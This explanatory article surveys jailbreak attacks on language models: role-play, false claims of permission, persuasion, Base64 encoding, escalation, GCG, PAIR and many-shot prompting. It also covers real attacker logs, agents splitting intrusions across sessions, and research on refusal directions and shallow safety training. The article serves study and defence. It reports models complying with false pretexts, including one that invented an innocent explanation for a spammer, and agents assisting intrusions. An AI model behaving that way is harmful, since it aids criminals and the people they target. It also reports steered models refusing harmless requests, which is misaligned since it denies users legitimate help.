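# Jailbreak attacks on language models, and whether a model's ethical propensities predict its harmful output

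## What a jailbreak is, and why ethical propensities might matter

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a safety-trained language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, malicious software and much else. The attacker changes only the input, not the model itself. In 2024, a group at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou suggested that a model's tendency to make unethical choices when nobody is attacking it might also make it easier to jailbreak.

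### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they have the model predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024) explain in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* that nobody has to label this text by hand, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

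Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Along with grammar, facts and programming, the model learns much of what people write when they threaten, cheat and abuse one another, because large collections of text include such writing. The training objective rewards accurate prediction, whether the text is a threatening letter or a thank-you note.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. Its most visible result is the refusal, a response that declines all of a request or only the harmful part.

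Safety training works from examples, so its effect on new prompts depends on how well the model generalises from them. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a repeating cycle in which developers patch the weaknesses that attackers find and attackers look for new ones. The people who rate answers for training also make mistakes, and training on their approval can produce a model that flatters them. Safety training usually doesn't erase what the model learned in pretraining. It mostly changes which responses are likely, so a jailbreak can still bring out the underlying knowledge.

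Many companies also use safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. When a classifier blocks an answer, the user sees something much like a refusal, even though the main model may have written the harmful text.

### What makes a prompt a jailbreak

A survey of jailbreak research, *SoK* (2026), gives a formal definition. Take a harmful request P that a safety-trained model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to the request and sends the result, so the model's response is

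R = M(T(P)).

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then compares R with P. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original request:

Judge(R, P) = true.

The judge uses the original request rather than the transformed one because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. An attack that only gets the model to answer a different, harmless question has failed, even though the model did not refuse. Researchers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output.

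A jailbreak also requires that the model would normally refuse the request. If a model supplies dangerous material in answer to the plain request, its output is harmful, but nobody has jailbroken it. This distinction affects how models compare. Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 harmful requests without an attack, and the same 40 plus 20 more under attack. Model B answers none without an attack and 50 under attack. Model A gives more harmful answers under attack (60 against 50), but the attack overcame only a third of A's refusals (20 of 60) and half of B's (50 of 100). Which model is easier to jailbreak therefore depends on whether one counts harmful answers or the share of refusals overcome, and anyone who links jailbreaking to ethics has to choose one of these measures.

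Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on the fragility of safety training, distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and observe outputs, from white-box attackers, who have access to the model's weights and internal states. A white-box attacker can use the weights to search for a prompt that works. This still counts as a jailbreak because the search doesn't change the model.

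People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the software writer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. In a prompt injection, an attacker typically hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, notes that a third party mounts this kind of injection and that the user is often the victim, for instance when hidden text gets an email assistant to forward private messages. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) models jailbreaks this way, assuming that the user is malicious and that the company and the system are benign.

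The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not fully settled. NIST also has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides the developer's instructions, and hidden text on a web page can itself contain a jailbreak. But the two problems relate differently to a model's ethics. Forwarding an email is not wrong in itself, so a model that obeys a planted instruction to forward one is not necessarily lax about wrongdoing. It may only have misidentified who gave the instruction.

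Retraining a model to remove its refusals, which NIST calls "fine-tuning circumvention", is different from jailbreaking it. Retraining requires some control over the weights, which an attacker can get by downloading an openly released model or by using a company's fine-tuning service. Afterwards the model answers plain requests, so the attacker needs no clever prompt. For a jailbreak, the attacker only needs to be able to send the model a query.

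### What a model can do, tends to do and can be made to do

Arguments about dangerous output often confuse capability, propensity and vulnerability. For a model that keeps a small company's books, capability is whether it could produce a convincing false invoice. Propensity is whether it produces one, or endorses doing so, when the accounts look bad and nobody is attacking it. Vulnerability is how readily it produces the invoice once a user has been refused and starts reworking the prompt.

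Official documents make similar distinctions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as the propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) commits the companies that sign it to assessing severe risks from their most advanced models, and it groups the sources of those risks into separate lists. The list of capabilities includes offensive hacking and deception. The list of propensities, which the Code describes as "inclinations or tendencies", includes disregard for human values, lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" is in another list, along with factors such as the level of human oversight.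 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that the Code requires developers to look beyond what their models are capable of.

The distinction affects testing. For evaluations in general, the *Code of Practice* calls for giving testers access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and it warns that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. It also calls for testing safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

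A model can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on another. If developers filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, an attacker might get past every refusal and still obtain nothing useful, because the model lacks the knowledge. Gaps in training can also make a model vulnerable, regardless of its ethics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. Limited safety training in a language such as Swahili is a simpler explanation for this than the model having laxer values in Swahili than in English.

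### The hypothesis and its status

The suggestion that a model's ethical propensities are linked to its vulnerability to jailbreaks comes from Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*. They gave language models questionnaires, partly borrowed from human psychology, on how likely they were to do things such as falsify time records or spread rumours about a colleague. They thought the ethical scores deserved attention because a model willing to take ethical risks "may be more prone to output unethical content", especially under attacks such as jailbreak prompts.

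That prediction covers ordinary use as well as attacks, but the word "especially" suggests that the gap in harmful output between a lax model and a strict one should widen under attack. A strong enough attack might instead bring every model to about the same rate of harmful output, in which case propensities would matter for weak attacks but hardly at all for strong ones.

Zeng and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They offered it as one of three reasons for measuring propensities. The others were that people ask chatbots for advice on real ethical dilemmas and that models can influence their users' values. They gave a general questionnaire about risk to twelve models and a longer one about ethics to nine, one of which refused to answer it. They then looked for social bias by having models answer as politicians, artists, teachers and other roles. None of the experiments included a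 jailbreak or measured harmful output in any other way, so the paper has no vulnerability figures to compare with its scores. Just before the hypothesis, the paper makes a stronger claim, which it also does not establish, that ethical risk scores are "directly related to the safety of the content" that models generate.

Ethical propensities could still plausibly predict harmful output. Safety training shapes both how a model answers questions about cheating and how it handles a request for malicious software, so a model with limited safety training might do badly on both. An attack may also succeed more easily if the model is already close to complying.

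However, much of the ethical questionnaire concerns petty misconduct, such as stepping on the seats of a bus, whereas the jailbreaks that worry governments are attempts to get help with weapons and cyberattacks. A model can tolerate petty misconduct and still refuse to help make nerve agents. A model's answers about hypothetical conduct may also differ from what it does when given a task. If they do, its scores could be stable and still not predict harmful output.

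### Three claims to test

The hypothesis is currently too vague to confirm or refute. It covers at least three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim closest to the original wording is that models with worse ethical propensities are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than other models. To test it, researchers would measure both properties in many models and look for a correlation. A correlation would not show that one property causes the other. A developer that does extensive safety training probably improves both its models' answers about ethics and their resistance to jailbreaks, so the two could be correlated even if neither affected the other. The correlation could still be useful, since a questionnaire takes little effort to run and might serve as an early warning.

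Another claim is that a single model's propensities predict which subjects it is most vulnerable on. If the bookkeeping model treats expense fraud as minor and violence as grave, jailbreaks should succeed more often when they ask for help with fraud. Comparing subjects within one model holds the developer, model size and general training fixed, which avoids many of the problems with comparing different models. But developers have good reason to concentrate safety training on the gravest harms, so a model could be strict and robust on weapons, and lenient and vulnerable on petty fraud, only because its training covered weapons better.

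The remaining, causal claim is that changing a model's ethical propensities also changes its vulnerability to jailbreaks. The most direct test would be to train one model to make more ethical or less ethical choices, and run the same attacks before and after. Training a model towards unethical choices may also remove its refusals, which would amount to accidental fine-tuning circumvention. Researchers therefore have to check that the retrained model still refuses harmful requests made without a jailbreak. If it doesn't, they can learn little about jailbreaks from a rise in harmful output.

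Either of these claims can be true without the other. If spending on safety training improves both propensities and robustness, models with better propensities will also be more robust, even though changing the propensities alone would not affect robustness. A small causal effect could also be hidden by all the other differences between models, so that a comparison across models would find no link even though the retraining experiments did.

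## The kinds of jailbreak attack

Whether a model's ethics could affect its vulnerability depends partly on how the attack works. Some attackers argue that a crime is justified, and the model's response could then depend on whether it accepts the moral argument. But a harmful request written in a cipher may succeed only because safety training never covered ciphers. Attacks differ in what the attacker can see of the model, whether they take one message or several, and what they change about the request or its context.

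### Access and number of messages

White-box attackers can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a given answer, while black-box attackers see only the model's replies. Other attackers fall between the two. Some can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, and others develop a prompt on an openly released model and then try it on a closed one.

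How well a prompt transfers to another model depends on the kind of attack. In *SoK*'s tests, prompts from one persuasion attack succeeded 36% of the time on models other than the one they were developed on, compared with less than 4% for a cipher attack. Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, also found that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. They attribute this to natural-language attacks exploiting internal representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.

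In a one-message attack, the model receives the whole request before it answers, though the request may be disguised. In a conversation, the attacker can spread the request over several messages, none of which looks alarming on its own, and can try a different approach after a refusal.

### What the attack alters

Developers have to assume that safety training will generalize to new prompts. Each class of jailbreak attack exploits a different way in which it fails to generalize.

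Role-play and fiction change who appears to be speaking, or whether the events appear to be real. The attacker has the model answer as some character, or places the request inside a story. Developers rely on the refusals of the default assistant carrying over to every other persona the model adopts, and often they don't. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, asked 48 master's students in Rome to spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The students used role-play, fiction or a similar framing in 51% of their 1,364 conversations, more than any other family of techniques, and 15% of those conversations succeeded. (Some of the tasks, such as making the model reveal a hidden word, involved no harmful content.)

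Some attackers make a request look legitimate by falsely claiming permission. They may say that they own the computer system they want to attack, or that they are testing it for a client. They may also tell the model that it is running in a special mode without restrictions. Developers can train a model to ignore claims about special modes, since these are almost always false. Claims about the user are harder to handle, because honest professionals make them every day and the model usually can't check them. To help those professionals, a model has to assume that people mostly tell the truth about their situation.

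In a persuasion attack, the attacker makes the request openly and gives the model reasons to grant it, such as appeals to logic, authority, urgency, sympathy or a greater good. Safety training is supposed to make models judge a request by its harm, whatever arguments come with it, but models also learn from human writing, in which arguments do change people's minds. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites an earlier finding that stronger models can be more susceptible to persuasion than weaker ones. A model's values seem most likely to matter when the attacker uses moral justification, because the attacker is then arguing that the harmful act is right.

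Some attacks put a request into an unusual language or encoding, which changes its form but keeps its meaning. Pretraining teaches a capable model to read rare languages and simple codes, but most safety training examples are in ordinary text, so the model can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. The attack therefore works only on models that can read the altered request. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models. When forbidden questions were written in Base64, a common text encoding, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 49% of them and Llama 3 to none. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when they were asked plainly, so it probably couldn't understand the encoded ones.

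In a gradual escalation attack, the conversation starts harmlessly and each message moves a little closer to the harmful request. According to *SoK*, most safety training data consists of short, single exchanges, so a long conversation differs from the conditions in which the model learned to refuse. ActorBreaker, one such attack, succeeded between 25% and 80% of the time on each of the ten models in the survey's tests, which date from 2023 to 2025.

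Machine-optimised text comes from an algorithm that searches for token strings that make a compliant answer more likely. Safety training is designed for prompts that look roughly like things people write, but the search can produce text that means nothing to a human reader. These attacks tend to succeed either very often or very rarely. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a written prompt with an automated search, succeeded more than 90% of the time on six of the ten models in *SoK* and 5% of the time or less on the other four.

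Some attackers fill the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt, to get the model to comply too. Developers assume that safety training will outweigh whatever the model picks up from a single prompt, but that assumption becomes less reliable as models accept longer prompts.

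In a repeated-tries attack, the attacker sends the same request many times with small random variations, such as altered capitals or shuffled letters, until one attempt gets through. This works because safety training makes refusal likely but not certain, so a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites high success rates for the method against leading models such as GPT-4o, but it had the lowest average success rate of the 13 attacks in *SoK*, at 18%. Differences in the number of tries may explain much of the gap.

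### Why published taxonomies disagree

Researchers have not settled on one list of attack classes, mainly because they sort attacks by different things. *SoK* sorts them into seven types by their "dominant" mechanism. Giarrusso and colleagues also have seven types, but sort by how the wording influences the model. Chu and colleagues use six categories, based on how the attacker produces the prompt. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) objects that earlier schemes mostly capture style or method of generation, and sorts harmful prompts by the kind of cyberattack they would assist, such as phishing.

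Two taxonomies can therefore classify the same attacks differently. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to a request, while PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose. Chu and colleagues call both "feedback-based" attacks, because each improves its prompt using the results of earlier attempts. *SoK* separates them, placing GCG with attacks that exploit a model's internal signals and PAIR with attacks that use another language model. Chu and colleagues' grouping makes more sense for studying how attackers search, but the one in *SoK* is probably more useful for studying defences, since a filter that catches meaningless strings will not catch fluent prose.

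Papers also disagree about long runs of examples. Bugnot and colleagues treat them as a way to build up harmful intent over many turns. Giarrusso and colleagues describe them, more accurately, as many demonstrations within a single prompt, and they group these with gradual escalation under "data poisoning", a term security researchers more often use for tampering with training data.

Some lists classify attacks by more than one criterion. *JailMeter* (2026) uses five types: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. These types overlap, because a person can conduct a multi-turn attack by hand. *JailMeter* leaves out methods that change only a model's text-generation settings, because they produce no attack prompt to test. Chu and colleagues give such methods their own category, though the methods are not jailbreaks if a jailbreak is defined as a crafted input.

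Many attacks would fit several classes even if researchers agreed on a single list. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, the best-known early jailbreak, combines a fictional persona with instructions that conflict with the model's rules. Most of the conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected needed more than one label. In their taxonomy, a false claim to be a security professional could count as a claim of privilege, an appeal to authority or a harmless-looking framing.

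In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most jailbreaks that look new reuse a common set of skills in new combinations. To test this, they trained models on varied combinations of these skills instead of on individual attacks. They report that this substantially improved robustness to attacks that were not in the training data, including multi-turn ones. Different classes of jailbreak may also overlap inside the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) describes an adjustment to a model's internal activity, derived from one class of jailbreak, that also weakened very different classes.

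Combining techniques does not reliably make an attack stronger. Bugnot and colleagues took twelve simple ways of transforming a prompt and tested all 132 ordered pairs on 520 harmful requests and three models. Most pairs did no better than one of their parts alone, often because one transformation undid or interfered with the other. A small number did better than either part. Unlike random pairs, the successful combinations that circulate online have been heavily selected.

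These disagreements affect any test of whether a model's ethical propensities predict its harmful output. For example, a researcher testing whether ethically lax models are especially vulnerable to moral persuasion first has to decide whether an appeal to a fictional emergency counts as persuasion or as fiction, and the result could depend on that choice.

### Attacks in actual use

Jailbreaking began largely as a hobby. From early 2023 to 2024, people uploaded all-purpose jailbreak prompts to a website called JailbreakChat and voted on which ones worked (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025). An earlier study that Hussain summarises identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Their favourite strategies were unrestricted personas, storytelling, claimed exemptions from the rules and appeals to set ethics aside.

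Fixed prompts of this kind tend to become less effective over time. Chu and colleagues tested the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat and found that they succeeded at most 2% of the time on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, although the most popular one still worked on every question with DeepSeek-V3. While preparing tests of ChatGPT in spring 2026, Hussain found that it frequently refused well-known jailbreak phrases.

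In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 newer jailbreaks from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each one in 71 ways and sent the rewritten prompts to nine commercial models. Of these attempts, 2.0% clearly produced harmful content. Emotional manipulation succeeded most often, at 4.9%, compared with 3.5% for role-play and 2.7% for Base64. The overall figure may understate how well these jailbreaks work, because another 44.9% of responses were ambiguous or partly compliant, and automatic rewriting may have spoiled prompts that worked in their original form.

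Most people's attempts are also not very elaborate. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations in a collection of 2.2 million, and found mostly negligible differences on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. They take this as a sign that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks get. But they identified attempts by the toxicity of the user's language, so a polite and carefully misleading request would have counted as an ordinary conversation.

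Many of the jailbreaks criminals use seem to be polite, misleading requests. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of AI prompt logs and other files that hackers had accidentally left exposed. *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Attackers commonly claimed to own the target system, or described the work as a hacking competition or a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The model often complied without asking for proof.

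In one case, a man running a bulk-email operation asked a model whether he could legally email tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. The man then claimed that they were former users of his service. The model accepted this, reversed its assessment and invented an innocent explanation for the evidence against him. It could do so while still holding that deceiving strangers is wrong, because the false claim changed the facts it was judging. A model with excellent ethical propensities could therefore fail in the same way.

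Models sometimes resisted. One built a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic but later refused to keep improving it. Another objected to probing a messaging app for weaknesses, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which needed no jailbreak.

We can't tell from the logs how often such claims succeed, because Cisco Talos gives no count of attempts and refusals, and the sample consists of people careless enough to expose their own files. The researchers sometimes could not tell whether a user was a criminal or a legitimate tester. How well such a claim works also depends on the subject. In *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026), Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos says that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Far fewer people have an honest need for help with a nerve agent, so a bare claim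 of permission would probably be less effective there.

Some harmful requests succeed without a jailbreak. Hussain obtained substantive help with surveillance from ChatGPT for 33 of 55 plainly worded requests, and for 40 of 55 that used jailbreak techniques. The two sets contained different requests, some of them close to ordinary technical work, so the difference of seven doesn't measure how much the techniques helped.

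Laboratory attacks and real ones differ partly because researchers and criminals have different goals. A researcher needs a method that works across a benchmark, and can use a lot of computation to search for successful prompts. In *SoK*, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens on average to attack one small model, while an attack that recast requests as programming tasks used fewer than 900. A criminal usually wants help with one task, and can stop at the first pretext that gets the model to comply.

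### Automated attackers and agents

Language models can now write jailbreak prompts. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's response, and the attacker model revises the prompt and tries again. A related method, TAP, explores several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones. Automation is better thought of as a way of producing attacks than as a separate kind of attack, since an attacker model can use role-play, persuasion or escalation as a person would.

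These methods produce varied, natural prose that is hard to filter. PAIR and TAP still succeeded more than 15% of the time when Chu and colleagues combined all eight defences they tested. By contrast, a single filter reduced the success rate to zero for LLM-Adaptive, which starts from a fixed human-written prompt.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, need even less help. Hagendorff and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Bugnot and colleagues, found that such models could plan and carry out multi-turn jailbreaks on their own with near-perfect success. According to work by Panfilov and colleagues cited in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), automation also extends to the design of attack algorithms. Any limit on how elaborate human jailbreaks become may not apply to automated attackers.

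The targets have changed too, as many models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and keep notes from one session to the next. An agent's harmful output can include actions, such as breaking into a computer system, as well as instructions. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes logs from a campaign against Mexican government bodies in which the attackers tried jailbreaks, repeatedly reworked their prompts and used Claude at several stages of the intrusion.

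Agents also make the distinction between a single message and a conversation less clear. Cisco Talos found one attacker who had written a claim of authorisation into a model's persistent memory, so that it applied to every later session. Others split risky work across sessions and files. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit divided whole intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents, wrote the agents' instructions in neutral language and gave no single agent the full objective. The researchers found almost no sign that the models objected. An agent that receives only a harmless-looking part of a task has little reason to refuse it, and stricter ethical propensities would not give it the missing context.

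## How refusal works inside a model, and why it gives way

In most jailbreaks, the model receives the whole harmful request and answers it anyway, unlike in attacks that split a task among several agents. Whether better ethics could have prevented this depends on what goes wrong between reading the request and writing the response.

### From request to response

Suppose a user asks the bookkeeping model for a false invoice. The model splits the request into tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers.) Each token's activations depend on those of the tokens before it, so by the end of the request they contain information about the whole request. The chat software then adds a few markers to show that the user's turn has ended and the assistant's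 has begun. From the activations at the last marker, the model calculates the probability of each possible first token of the response. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token.

For the model to refuse, its activations have to represent the request as harmful, and this has to make a refusal likely by the last marker. The response then has to open as a refusal and continue as one. An attack can interfere at any of these points. When researchers say that a model "recognises" harm or "believes" that a request is harmful, they usually mean only that its activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests.

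### Two ways for safety training to fail

The best-known early explanation of jailbreaks concerned training rather than activations. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text well, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a company trains a recipe assistant to obey formatting instructions and to warn about allergens, and a user asks for a pancake recipe in exactly twelve words. The assistant can hardly fit the warning within the limit, so it leaves the warning out if its training rewarded obedience more strongly. An attacker creates the same kind of conflict on purpose by writing a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or continuing a text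 unnaturally.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. If every allergen warning in the recipe assistant's training examples was in English prose, a user who asks for a recipe in Welsh verse may get a good one with no warning. This happens because the assistant's cooking knowledge extends to Welsh verse but its habit of giving warnings doesn't, not because the two goals conflict.

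Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks, which they tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the strongest models of the time. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that they had adapted from the developers' own safety testing. To test whether the conflict between goals was responsible, the researchers took one attack and reversed the instructions that made refusing difficult. The attack then produced no harmful output.

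These results support the theory without showing what happens inside the model, and both models are long out of date. But researchers still use the two categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) relies on mismatched generalisation to explain how a model might resist several techniques separately and fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. (Most of the random pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested were no stronger than their parts, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough.)

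Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because size does not change which goals training rewards, and a more capable model can decode more kinds of disguised requests. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Ethical propensities could plausibly matter when objectives compete, because a model with a stronger aversion to fraud might give safety more weight. They would help against mismatched generalisation only if they carried over to unfamiliar inputs better than trained refusals do.

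### The first few words

Safety training also acts mostly on the opening of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base version, which has had no safety training, start its responses with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In the same test on the base version of Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

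The base models could do this because, in pretraining text, people who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely. To test this, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

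A little arithmetic shows why this makes a model fragile. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

Suppose the two factors start at 0.5 and 0.9, which makes the harmful answer 45% likely. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the probability falls to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in any ordinary test. But if something gets the model past the first token, it will still complete the harmful answer 90% of the time.

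Llama 2 behaved in much this way. When its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time. This helps to explain two kinds of attack from the previous section. Searches such as GCG usually look for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, because such an opening is often enough to get a harmful answer. Repeated tries can work because a response that happens not to open with a refusal may go on to answer the harmful request in full.

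Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

They therefore wrote artificial examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and trained Llama 2 on them. The rate of harmful output after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model's general quality barely changed. The training also weakened GCG, whose success rate on the same set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

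Shallow training also helps explain why retraining can undo refusals so quickly. After ordinary retraining on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 88.9% of requests. The figure was 4.6% when the same retraining also kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values.

The problem has persisted since Llama 2 was released in 2023. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a common training method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, with a staged version of the same method. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response.

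A refusal is therefore weak evidence about a model's ethics. Safety training may have given the model a general disposition against fraud, or may have taught it to begin with "I cannot" when a request resembles the ones in its training data. In either case, the model would refuse a plain request for a false invoice.

### A direction for refusal

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's activations. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of changes to the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for each model by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

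The researchers studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, and in all of them refusal depended largely on one such direction. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous and that nobody should attempt the poses without guidance. It refused because the researchers had changed its activations, not for the reason it gave. They found that machine-optimised attack strings weakened the same direction, so at least one class of jailbreak acts on this mechanism.

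Later work has complicated this account. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the suppression experiment and found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, so something else was producing the remaining refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used a more flexible search and found regions of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal. Some of these directions were independent, meaning that suppressing one did not change how strongly another appeared in the activations.

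*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Some categories concern safety, such as refusals of hate speech, and others don't, such as refusals of questions too incomplete to answer or of tasks the model is unable to do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The safety categories resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

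Strengthening any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, and it increased refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. With one, the model cited a policy, and with another it asked for missing information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found that refusing harmful requests and declining to answer for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction, though each also has parts of its own.

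The simplest reading of these results is that models use the same mechanism to decline for many different reasons. That would explain why one direction has so much influence over refusal. It would also mean that much of what the direction represents has nothing to do with morality, since a model can use the same mechanism to decline a question it lacks the information to answer.

Jailbreaks may defeat a shared refusal mechanism in different ways. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods. They trained small classifiers on five models' activations, recorded before any response, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on familiar kinds of attack, and more than 80% for three of the models, but they often did worse than guessing on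 kinds absent from their training data. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, for which predictions carried over better to new kinds of attack.

Kirch and colleagues also used their classifiers to make the models more or less compliant. Non-linear classifiers, which can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures, produced larger and more reliable effects. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit different features of a prompt, even if many of them ultimately make the same kind of refusal less likely.

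### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could have represented harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

In one study, researchers examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last marker before the response. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, but those for accepted harmless requests at the second. The activations seemed to reflect mainly whether the request was harmful at the first position, and whether the model would refuse at the second. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were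 almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only around 0.1 in Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two directions had different effects. They gave a model a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses a request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it decline.

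In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader reasonably objected that a model that answers "No" to a question has answered it, so the test does not show the refusal direction causing a real refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting words of refusal whose meaning depends on the context. They also said it was unclear whether models represent the idea of declining at all, beyond the words they use for it. This fits the finding that safety training concentrates on opening phrases.

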